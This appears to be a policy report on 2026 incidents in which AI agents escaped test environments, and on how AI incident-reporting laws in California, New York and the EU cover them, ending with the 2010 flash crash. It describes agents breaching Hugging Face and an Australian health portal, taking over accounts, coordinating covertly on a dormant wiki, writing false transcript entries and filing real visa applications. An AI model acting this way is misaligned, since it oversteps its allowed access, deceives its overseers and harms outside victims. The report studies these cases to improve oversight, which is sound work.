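The agents also left evidence in public. *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion*, by the security company HiddenLayer, draws on more than 500 files that the agents had placed in public repositories. A public archive that regularly copied the settings of datasets on Hugging Face had also preserved some of the malicious files, but it was offline by 9 August, less than four weeks after the attack ended. Public evidence can disappear about as fast as the logs that developers delete after 30 days.

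The more surprising discoveries were about other incidents. In early September the Nightingale collective, a group of independent AI safety researchers, reported that agents had used a dormant German programming wiki as a message board. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports about 18,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The posts began in May, and anyone could read them.

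The researchers had to work out whose agents had made the edits. About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI often uses. But many other companies rent servers from Azure, so an Azure address doesn't show which company was using the server. The attribution became much firmer when OpenAI acknowledged the case.

As Willison notes, the collective published its data, which let other people continue the search. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent German researcher, used his own AI agent to search the web for the odd names and phrases that the agents had used. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), he and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were a handful of posts, and the volunteers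 couldn't connect most of the sites to any company. Their method is also more likely to find agents that write like the ones they already know, so it would probably miss another developer's agents or any that left no text.

Wiedermann-Moeller later found that OpenAI's agents had done more in May than the company's August report described. *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, gives his evidence that they took over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to its servers as early as 13 May. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were testing the network for ways in, but found no sign that the agents succeeded. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the newly found activity. OpenAI's report does describe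 an agent using a token that day to look for a file, so the dispute is about whether that account was adequate.

Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught the probing in May. That may be right, but OpenAI might not have acted on another warning. Its staff saw unauthorised internet access in May, and in June they traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue.

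The same story covers RubyGems, a public repository of software packages for the Ruby programming language. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees realised their agents were behind malicious activity there only after the Nightingale collective found it. If this is right, outsiders with a few public traces found something that OpenAI had missed despite having far better records. The outsiders started from where the harm occurred, while OpenAI would have had to pick out the relevant sessions from an enormous number of test runs.

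Researchers affiliated with Parse and Palisade Research published a further reconstruction from public traces on 25 September, a month after the official reports. The table compares what each group of records contributed.

| Records | What they revealed | What they could not show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Commands on its servers, credentials taken, data opened | Whose agents they were |
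| Logs from the agents' outside base | Actions the agents prepared or sent from there | What happened inside OpenAI before they got there |
| OpenAI's transcripts and message board | Tasks, reasoning and cooperation between agents | Which customers' data Hugging Face had lost, and what the agents did where the transcripts were incomplete or false |
| Posts and files on public sites | Activity that OpenAI had not disclosed | Who ran the agents, in most cases, and what else they did |

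Even together, these records leave gaps. Many agents stopped at once around the start of 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. They also couldn't rule out that agents altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because the agents had gained control of the system that held it by then. They thought this was unlikely because they had seen no successful attempt to delete a message. No one has established how many other sites the agents used.

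### OpenAI's disclosures and its critics

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the attack the same day it understood that its own agents were responsible, and it told the public the next day. A week later it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. In August it published its technical report and let the outside reviewers publish theirs. Dubach defends this kind of revision in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, because a dated correction preserves what a company knew at each point. Waiting until August to publish anything would have been worse for defenders at other companies.

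Some early statements were narrower than they sounded. Dubach records that OpenAI said its next model, Astra, was not involved. According to the August report, a different model from the same family regained administrator access to OpenAI's shared service on 19 July. Both statements can be true, because the attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but OpenAI's statement would have given readers little idea of the later incident.

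OpenAI's critics wanted more detail, sooner. Ticong (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces, the step-by-step record of what they did. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the report on the German wiki, told Axios that OpenAI should have reported that case immediately. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. The public record doesn't show whether it did.

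OpenAI replied that it was committed to transparency and would share what it learned as its review continued. It also conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In September it promised a framework for disclosing similar events, and by mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

Whatever the law required, these complaints cover two different failures. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI's staff apparently didn't know what their agents had done, so a promise to disclose known incidents wouldn't have revealed it, and finding out would have taken a search of old logs. In the May and June events, some staff knew that agents were breaking out of their restrictions, and the company told neither Hugging Face nor the public. The case for blaming OpenAI's disclosure policy is stronger there, although the decision not to escalate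 the June alert suggests that the staff involved hadn't recognised it as something to disclose.

### Three other cases from 2026

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, so it could not question OpenAI or start its own investigation for three months. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Hugging Face, by contrast, had published its own findings before it knew who the attacker was, so OpenAI could check its evidence against them.

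Anthropic reviewed its old test runs and found that its models had intruded into three organisations. A similar review might have found the RubyGems activity. The public knows about the three intrusions because Anthropic chose to review the runs and publish what it found.

In a case involving Trajectory Labs and the research group Epoch AI, both sides published accounts. An outsider can compare two accounts and ask about differences, such as the date of first contact between OpenAI and Hugging Face, on which even OpenAI's own accounts differ by a day. Two accounts can still share a mistake or leave out the same facts. OpenAI and Hugging Face both attributed the attack to a search for solutions, and only the agents' own reasoning gave grounds to doubt that explanation.

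### One documented case and the many unseen ones

The Hugging Face breach shows that a developer can have weeks of warning in its own logs and still learn from the victim that its agents attacked somebody. It also shows that a victim can reconstruct thousands of actions without finding out who was responsible. One example is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, regardless of how common such incidents are.

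The breach can't show how often safeguards fail, because the incidents that become public are not a fair sample. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI-assisted monitoring, and it recovered the attacker's logs. The agents made thousands of attempts over several days and left files and messages in several places. A small business whose files an agent copied once, using a valid password, might never notice.

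A calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of how far this could distort the record. Suppose that an incident can become public in three independent ways. The victim may detect and announce it, with probability *v*. The developer may find it in its logs and disclose it, with probability *d*. Or outsiders may come across a trace, with probability *t*. The chance that the public hears about it at all is

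1 − (1 − *v*)(1 − *d*)(1 − *t*).

If the three routes have a 90%, 80% and 50% chance of exposing a conspicuous attack, the chance that at least one does is 99%. For a quiet attack, chances of 10%, 10% and 5% combine to about 23%. If 100 attacks of each kind occurred, the public would hear of 99 conspicuous ones and 23 quiet ones, so conspicuous attacks would make up 81% of known cases but only half of all cases. This calculation assumes that the routes are independent. They weren't in July, since Hugging Face's records helped OpenAI recognise its own agents, but the bias towards conspicuous incidents doesn't depend on that assumption.

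A longer list of known cases has the same bias. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. These incidents are good evidence that the Hugging Face breach wasn't isolated, but without a denominator they don't give a rate. The dates on OpenAI's list are also hard to interpret, because its agents may have misbehaved most in May and June, or OpenAI may have searched those months' logs most carefully.

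## What must AI companies report, and to whom?

The public learned of most of the 2026 incidents because a company chose to publish, a victim noticed, or volunteers searched old websites. California and the European Union already require certain developers to report serious incidents to a government office, and New York will from 1 January 2027. But the American laws cover few incidents less serious than death or disaster. They also require reports from the company that trained the model, which often can't see what the model did in somebody else's product.

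### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties, one for developers of general-purpose models and one for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring or critical infrastructure. The table compares them with the two state laws.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 2 August 2026, but see below |
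| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Providers of the systems; deployers must alert them |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | Usually 15 days, less for deaths and critical infrastructure |
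| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office | National market surveillance authority |
| Internal use | Counts | Counts | Disputed | Counts once the system is in service |
| What the public sees | Yearly anonymised totals from 2027 | Yearly anonymised totals from 2028 | No routine publication | No routine publication |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

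- Weight theft: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its numerical parameters), alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophic harm: a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
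- Loss of control: the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The legislature had considered a wider duty. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reports that lawmakers narrowed a provision on hacking to cases where physical harm occurs, and cut the largest fines from $10 million to $1 million. SB 53's whistleblower protections may retain part of the wider version, since under them theft of model weights also counts if it damages property.

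Every developer above the computing threshold has to report, but the state can fine only a "large" one, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't have to include logs, the version of the model or the names of affected companies, which an investigator would need to match one company's records with another's.

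Members of the public can also submit reports to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), through the portal on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Cal OES may find it hard to anonymise its yearly totals because so few developers are above the threshold.

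New York copied most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, after amendments brought its definitions closer to California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeat the four categories almost word for word.

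The important difference is when the reporting periods start. California's 15 days start upon "discovering" an incident. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts its 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one did, so a developer can't gain time by delaying its own conclusion. The section doesn't specify whose knowledge counts, which could matter a great deal in a case like OpenAI's, where some staff had seen the warning signs but the leaders responsible for incidents had not.

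New York's new office, DIGIT, must also agree to any departure from the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries, and it will take reports from anyone. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) gives the fines as up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Hochul announced that developers would have to register with the state from November, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), but the reporting duty starts in January.

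### The European duties and their dates

The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models starts at a tenth of the American computing threshold and covers a wider range of harm. Serious incidents under the AI Act include a single death; serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Serious property damage counts even if the property is worth far less than a billion dollars.

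The Act only requires a report "without undue delay". Developers that sign the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice accept fixed deadlines for a first report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They also agree to provide the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause, which is much more than the plain statement California requires.

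If the Hugging Face breach counted, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it, five days after it recognised the agents as its own. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. It is less clear whether it had to, because the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. The agents were in a test, and most ran an unreleased model, but some ran one that OpenAI was already selling.

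Article 73 of the Act covers high-risk systems. Under the Act as passed in 2024, it applies from 2 August 2026, and Fernández Ashman and colleagues, writing in January, gave the same month. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 was not on the list of postponed articles, so it would still formally apply from August 2026. Wherever the postponement applies, though, Article 73 would have little practical effect until those rules start to apply.

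Fernández Ashman and colleagues also criticised the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that each incident involves one system and has one cause. They compare the risk this overlooks with the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and cut the value of shares by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. They also cite a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers split the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Neither would fit a form for recording which system failed and when. The draft also had no structured way for users, researchers or whistleblowers to report incidents. California and New York both provide one for the few events that qualify.

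The American laws have part of the same problem. California's law counts harm as catastrophic only if it arises from "a single incident". If an update to one model made agents destroy $5 million of data at each of 300 companies, the total would be $1.5 billion, well above the threshold, but a developer could argue that these were 300 separate incidents.

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

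On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the OpenAI breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also quotes the office's later statement that SB 53 isn't intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. If the breach had qualified, OpenAI's report would have been due by 4 August.

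Weight theft and loss of control qualify only if they cause death or bodily injury, and nobody reported any. The breach comes closer to qualifying as catastrophic harm, because the qualifying conduct includes both an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control. But it came nowhere near the threshold of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in property damage, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the billion.

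Only the deception category can apply without injury or damage. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) find each of that category's conditions open to argument.

In July, they thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but might also have used every available means to finish their task without hiding anything. After Snow testified, the outside reviewers reported the false entries in the agents' transcripts, which are stronger evidence of deception. The case that the agents subverted OpenAI's monitoring is weaker if the company is right that no such attempt affected its monitors' logs.

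SB 53's evaluation exclusion probably doesn't help OpenAI. It appears only in the deception category and covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself, while OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking in a closed environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion too broadly when it reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

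The hardest condition to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that almost every improvement in a model's abilities raises the harm it could do, and that this breach was far from causing mass injury. Someone could reply that 700 agents cooperating against an outside company is strong evidence about catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't define "materially", so a company's lawyers could defend either reporting the breach or not reporting it.

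The doubt is greater because all the conditions must hold at once. A lawyer who gave each of three conditions a 60% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance of all three at 0.6³, or about 22%. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes a developer decide whether its model was deceptive, and how much risk that reveals, before the developer has to report to the state, even though reports are supposed to help answer those questions.

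Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI's leaders also opposed it, but since the breach they have called for a stronger SB 53. Wiener told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong and expects to keep revising the rules.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the reports are confidential. Silence from Cal OES could mean that nothing reportable has happened, that companies haven't reported incidents they should have, or that Cal OES has received reports and kept them confidential.

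### Twenty visa applications and the federal response

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed visa applications with the US State Department during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government.

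Hoefer reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, then told developers to disclose such incidents immediately and repair any damage quickly. The order came without a reporting procedure, and within days the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to develop one.

It isn't clear what would happen to a developer that ignored the order. The news outlet CNA reported in September that no federal law generally requires AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm, and Congress hasn't passed one since. The guidance that three federal agencies published on 16 October is voluntary.

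That guidance comes from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It introduces the term "super intelligence control incident" ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for advanced AI). According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. A control near miss is an event that fell short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the developer, so it covers far more than SB 53 does. The visa applications would probably qualify, as would the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May.

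The guidance treats an action as instructed if an attacker directed it, for example through commands hidden in an email. This separates agents that break their limits from agents that attackers trick, and the two need different fixes. But the victim may not be able to tell which happened. The agent that paid a forged invoice did roughly what its user asked, so the payment would not count as a control incident even though the money went to a criminal.

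Under the guidance described in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organisations should meet any existing legal duties and then voluntarily share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. The guidance also encourages them to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. According to Hoefer, it also calls for tamper-resistant logs, preserved evidence and a root-cause analysis. If developers follow it, their private records will become more useful to investigators, even if outsiders never see them.

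An executive at the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance overlooks the organisations that rogue agents affect. He counts about 30 reports of unauthorised actions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, and estimates that the true number is over 80. About half reached an outside party. He has an interest in this view because Mitiga sells security services to potential victims, but his examples of delay are specific. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

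Strict deadlines wouldn't necessarily have shortened the wait in Philadelphia. New York's 72 hours start only when the developer learns of an incident, which may never happen if the developer doesn't search its logs. If Anthropic first learned of the tip on 28 September, a report on 1 October would have been on time.

### Older federal duties and new bills

Some laws that weren't written for AI also apply to AI incidents. CNA describes an SEC rule that gives a public company four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material to investors. The disclosure covers the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company. Because the test is the effect on the company's own investors, a very large developer may not have to disclose a breach that ruins a small victim. Private companies have no such duty, and Anthropic was still preparing its stock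 market listing in October 2026.

All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data, and some federal laws do the same in healthcare and finance. These duties apply to any company, so they could apply to a deployer that no AI law covers. But they depend on data being exposed, so they may not cover incidents like the deletion of PocketOS's database, in which an agent destroyed records without necessarily showing them to anyone.

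The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that conceals known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards. This authority gives developers a reason not to lie, but it does not require them to report regularly.

According to CNA, one bill before Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. A Senate proposal would create a duty of care, and the Commerce Secretary could ask companies for evidence of their precautions. The government would learn about particular events under the first proposal, but mostly about companies' procedures under the second. Congress had passed neither by early December.

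### Proposals to widen the duty

GovAI, an AI policy research group, makes seven recommendations in its September brief:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
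6. Pilot safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

Near-miss reporting could have alerted a regulator to OpenAI's warning signs in May or June, if staff had recognised them as reportable. The duty to preserve data would matter more for ordinary deployments, because developers delete many requests within 30 days. An independent investigation could have gone further than the one OpenAI permitted, which couldn't examine whether the company had responded well to what it knew. GovAI notes that even the EU doesn't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

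Arnold and Llerena would choose reportable events by how much each is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. Unexpected behaviour or signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking would qualify, even if no harm followed. They want an agency to have the power to revise the list, because an event that is alarming at first may be well understood two years later. They would reserve narrow categories like SB 53's for more burdensome disclosures.

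Officials can also change how they apply California's law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It argues that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and that how to sort incoming reports is an early decision with lasting effects. One member of the report's large writing group has since joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic, so the report reflects close knowledge of both government and industry but isn't entirely independent of either.

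In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would reduce the chance that California and New York each have only part of the information about the same issue.

Matias and Zhang of the Citizens and Technology Lab think that New York's law is wrong to start from the computing power used in training, because it doesn't show what an agent can do once somebody gives it tools. In their memo to the state, they recommend judging risk by how autonomous a system is, where it operates and which tools it can use. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

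Their other main proposal is to extend reporting along the whole supply chain, because the developer of an open-weight model often can't observe what happens to it. They also warn that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards success, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise this. If they are right, longer reports won't be enough without records the model can't influence. Without agreed standards for reports and their analysis, two companies could describe the same failure in ways that nobody can compare.

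### Would more reporting make AI safer?

Aviation offers the best-known case for near-miss reports. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the other airlines didn't hear about it. The US government then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

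Flying has become much safer since then, but better aircraft, training and air traffic control also contributed, so we can't tell from the trend how many lives the reports saved. The 1974 crash is better evidence for reporting, because one airline's passengers died from a specific hazard that another airline already knew about.

In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospital reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often hadn't thought of the event as something they should report, much like the OpenAI employees who traced an alert in June and let the test continue. Reporting worked better in 1999, when 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants led US health officials to recommend suspending a new rotavirus vaccine. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine within months, and later studies confirmed the link.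 The reports helped because officials investigated a small signal quickly and could compare vaccinated infants with others.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses for reports beyond preventing repeat incidents, such as finding new risks and helping insurers set prices. It compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries on several features, including whether a regulator or another agency runs each one. Such case studies are useful for design but can't isolate the effect of reporting on accidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) also draws on older systems to argue for a mixture of mandatory and voluntary reports.

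The most practical worry about wider AI reporting is that regulators would receive too many reports. Suppose a developer's agents do a million tasks a day and one in 10,000 crosses some minor limit. That company alone would file 100 reports a day, and a regulator reading them all could easily miss the one that mattered. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies combine routine events into periodic totals and keep urgent reports for the few that need a quick response. A quarterly table listing 9,000 minor violations in 90 million tasks would also give the total number of tasks, which incident databases lack. The developer would still decide which events were minor, so a regulator would have to inspect a sample.

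Legal exposure is a more serious obstacle. A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that all of this would be very useful to someone suing or prosecuting the company. The public-records exemptions in California and New York don't keep the reports secret from prosecutors. New York's office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who enforces the law.

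The fines are unlikely to outweigh the incentive to avoid reporting. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, since the threshold for a large developer is $500 million. A company that put its chance of getting caught at one in ten would expect to pay $100,000, and a single lawsuit could cost more. Matias and Zhang agree that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

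GovAI's safe harbours are meant to change that incentive. But protecting the company can harm the victim, since a firm that lost its data may need the report to prove its case. A regulator could adapt the aviation model by waiving its own penalties for near misses and minor violations that a company reports promptly, while leaving victims free to sue over real harm. Companies would still fear lawsuits after serious incidents, so reporting those would have to remain compulsory. Compulsory reporting also helps honest companies. Arnold and Llerena observe that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information get more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

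The present laws place little burden on small firms, because few of them train models above the computing threshold. The proposal to cover the whole supply chain could burden them more. A car rental software company recovering from a deleted database shouldn't have to produce a root-cause analysis of a model it can't inspect. But it could fill in a form like California's in a few minutes, and the developer or vendor could supply the technical part. Matias and Zhang themselves recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper.

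Reports can leak, and a file of unpatched weaknesses would attract hackers. California limits access to internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and both California and New York must leave trade secrets and security details out of their yearly reports. Such precautions can also limit useful sharing. SB 53 expressly lets California officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but it doesn't list the internal-use summaries, which may contain the earliest warnings. New York's law lets its office share both. Delaying disclosure of technical weaknesses briefly while the company fixes them would remove most of the danger and would be easier to justify than permanent secrecy.

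### The channels that no duty reaches

Reporting rules cover developers' own apps and programming interfaces best, because the company that must report also holds many of the relevant records. But a developer can report only what it notices. When a customer's software carries out the model's instructions, any harm appears in the customer's records, and SB 53 doesn't require the customer to report it to anyone.

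A cloud reseller that hosts a model but didn't train it isn't a frontier developer under the California or New York law, and neither is a vendor that builds someone else's model into its product. In the EU, the vendor would have to report if its product were a high-risk system, but ordinary bookkeeping software isn't on the list of high-risk uses. Contracts could fill some of this gap. Participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so the paper supplier waiting for its money still wouldn't be told.

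Both state laws cover internal use, but the incident definition leaves out most of what went wrong in 2026. The quarterly summaries cover "any assessment" the developer makes. Arnold and Llerena warn that, without minimum standards, a duty tied to assessments gives a company a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones. Secret government work is even harder to cover. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

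Reporting rules cover private copies of open-weight models the least. If a model is above the computing threshold, its developer must report incidents it discovers, but the developer has no logs from the private copies to check. If the model is below the threshold, California only encourages a report. The company running the copy has all the evidence, and it can delete the log without telling anyone unless the incident exposes personal data or falls under industry-specific rules.

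## How do US regulators reconstruct trading across many venues?

AI incident laws require a report after something has gone wrong, whereas US stock market rules require brokers and exchanges to routinely send a central database a record of every order they handle. The SEC proposed this database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after a crash that the agency was struggling to reconstruct.

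### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices were already falling because of the European debt crisis. Shortly after 2:30 p.m. they fell more than 5% further within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), about 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price. The rest fell further, and about 200 traded at close to zero. Some sold for a cent, apparently because the only bids left were "stub quotes". Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, post these very low bids to satisfy a rule that they always quote a price.

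Two agencies had to investigate because the SEC oversees shares and share options, while the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. When a future on the S&P 500 share index becomes cheaper than the shares in the index, traders buy the future and sell the shares, so a fall in one market quickly reaches the other. To find out where the fall began, investigators needed the records of both markets in chronological order.

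The SEC could easily obtain the public record of completed trades and of the best price on each exchange. But that record omits orders at any worse price, which are the vast majority of orders on any day. For those, staff had to combine data from the exchanges' own systems with data from two larger order-tracking systems, one of which could take ten days to return requested data. They used dozens of sources and had to adjust the time stamps to match. The data came to an estimated five to ten terabytes, and more than 17 million trades had taken place between 2 and 3 p.m. alone. The CFTC demanded information from more than 40 large futures traders, and by 18 May its staff had received over 307,000 files.

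The CFTC and SEC published their preliminary report 12 days after the crash. Their final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), is dated 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

The final report put a single large sale at the centre of events. As Mother Jones (2010) quotes it, a trader began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, at 2:32 p.m. The trader's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, "without regard to price or time". Such a rule can make a program sell faster during a panic. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, it sells 900 in the next. If panic raises the volume to 30,000, it sells 2,700, however far the price has fallen. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, at first bought some of the contracts. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day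 caused flash crash, say regulators*, they then sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m.

CME, the exchange where the contracts traded, objected to this account. In a response reproduced in Misunderstood Finance (2010), it pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and that the market mood was evident well before the sale. CME had a reason to defend trading on its own exchange, but Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, also thought the sale was only part of the explanation, writing in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

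The dispute was about what would have happened without the trader's sale, which better records can't settle by themselves. Nobody questioned how many contracts the trader sold. The futures records were already detailed enough for *The Flash Crash* to sort the 15,422 traders active in the main E-Mini contract that day by behavior and class 16 of them as high-frequency traders. The SEC had no comparable records for the whole stock market.

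### Blue sheets and separate audit trails

For decades regulators collected trading data by sending brokers questionnaires, one firm at a time. These were known as blue sheets, after the colour of the paper. Regulators made the forms electronic in the late 1980s, but they still had to ask each firm and wait for the data, typically up to ten business days.

Blue sheets identify the customer, which makes them useful for investigating insider trading. But they cover only completed trades, and for a long time they didn't give the time of the trade. In 2011 the SEC adopted a rule requiring the time, but only for trades by large traders.

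An audit trail also records orders that never lead to a trade. The main audit trails came out of enforcement cases. A 1996 settlement with the SEC required the brokers' self-regulatory body, now called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), to build the Order Audit Trail System (OATS) for shares listed on Nasdaq. A 2000 settlement required a group of options exchanges to build a similar system for options. OATS later expanded to cover shares listed on other exchanges, and FINRA added data from some of those exchanges. Even then, the SEC found that putting together a picture of the whole market was slow and prone to error.

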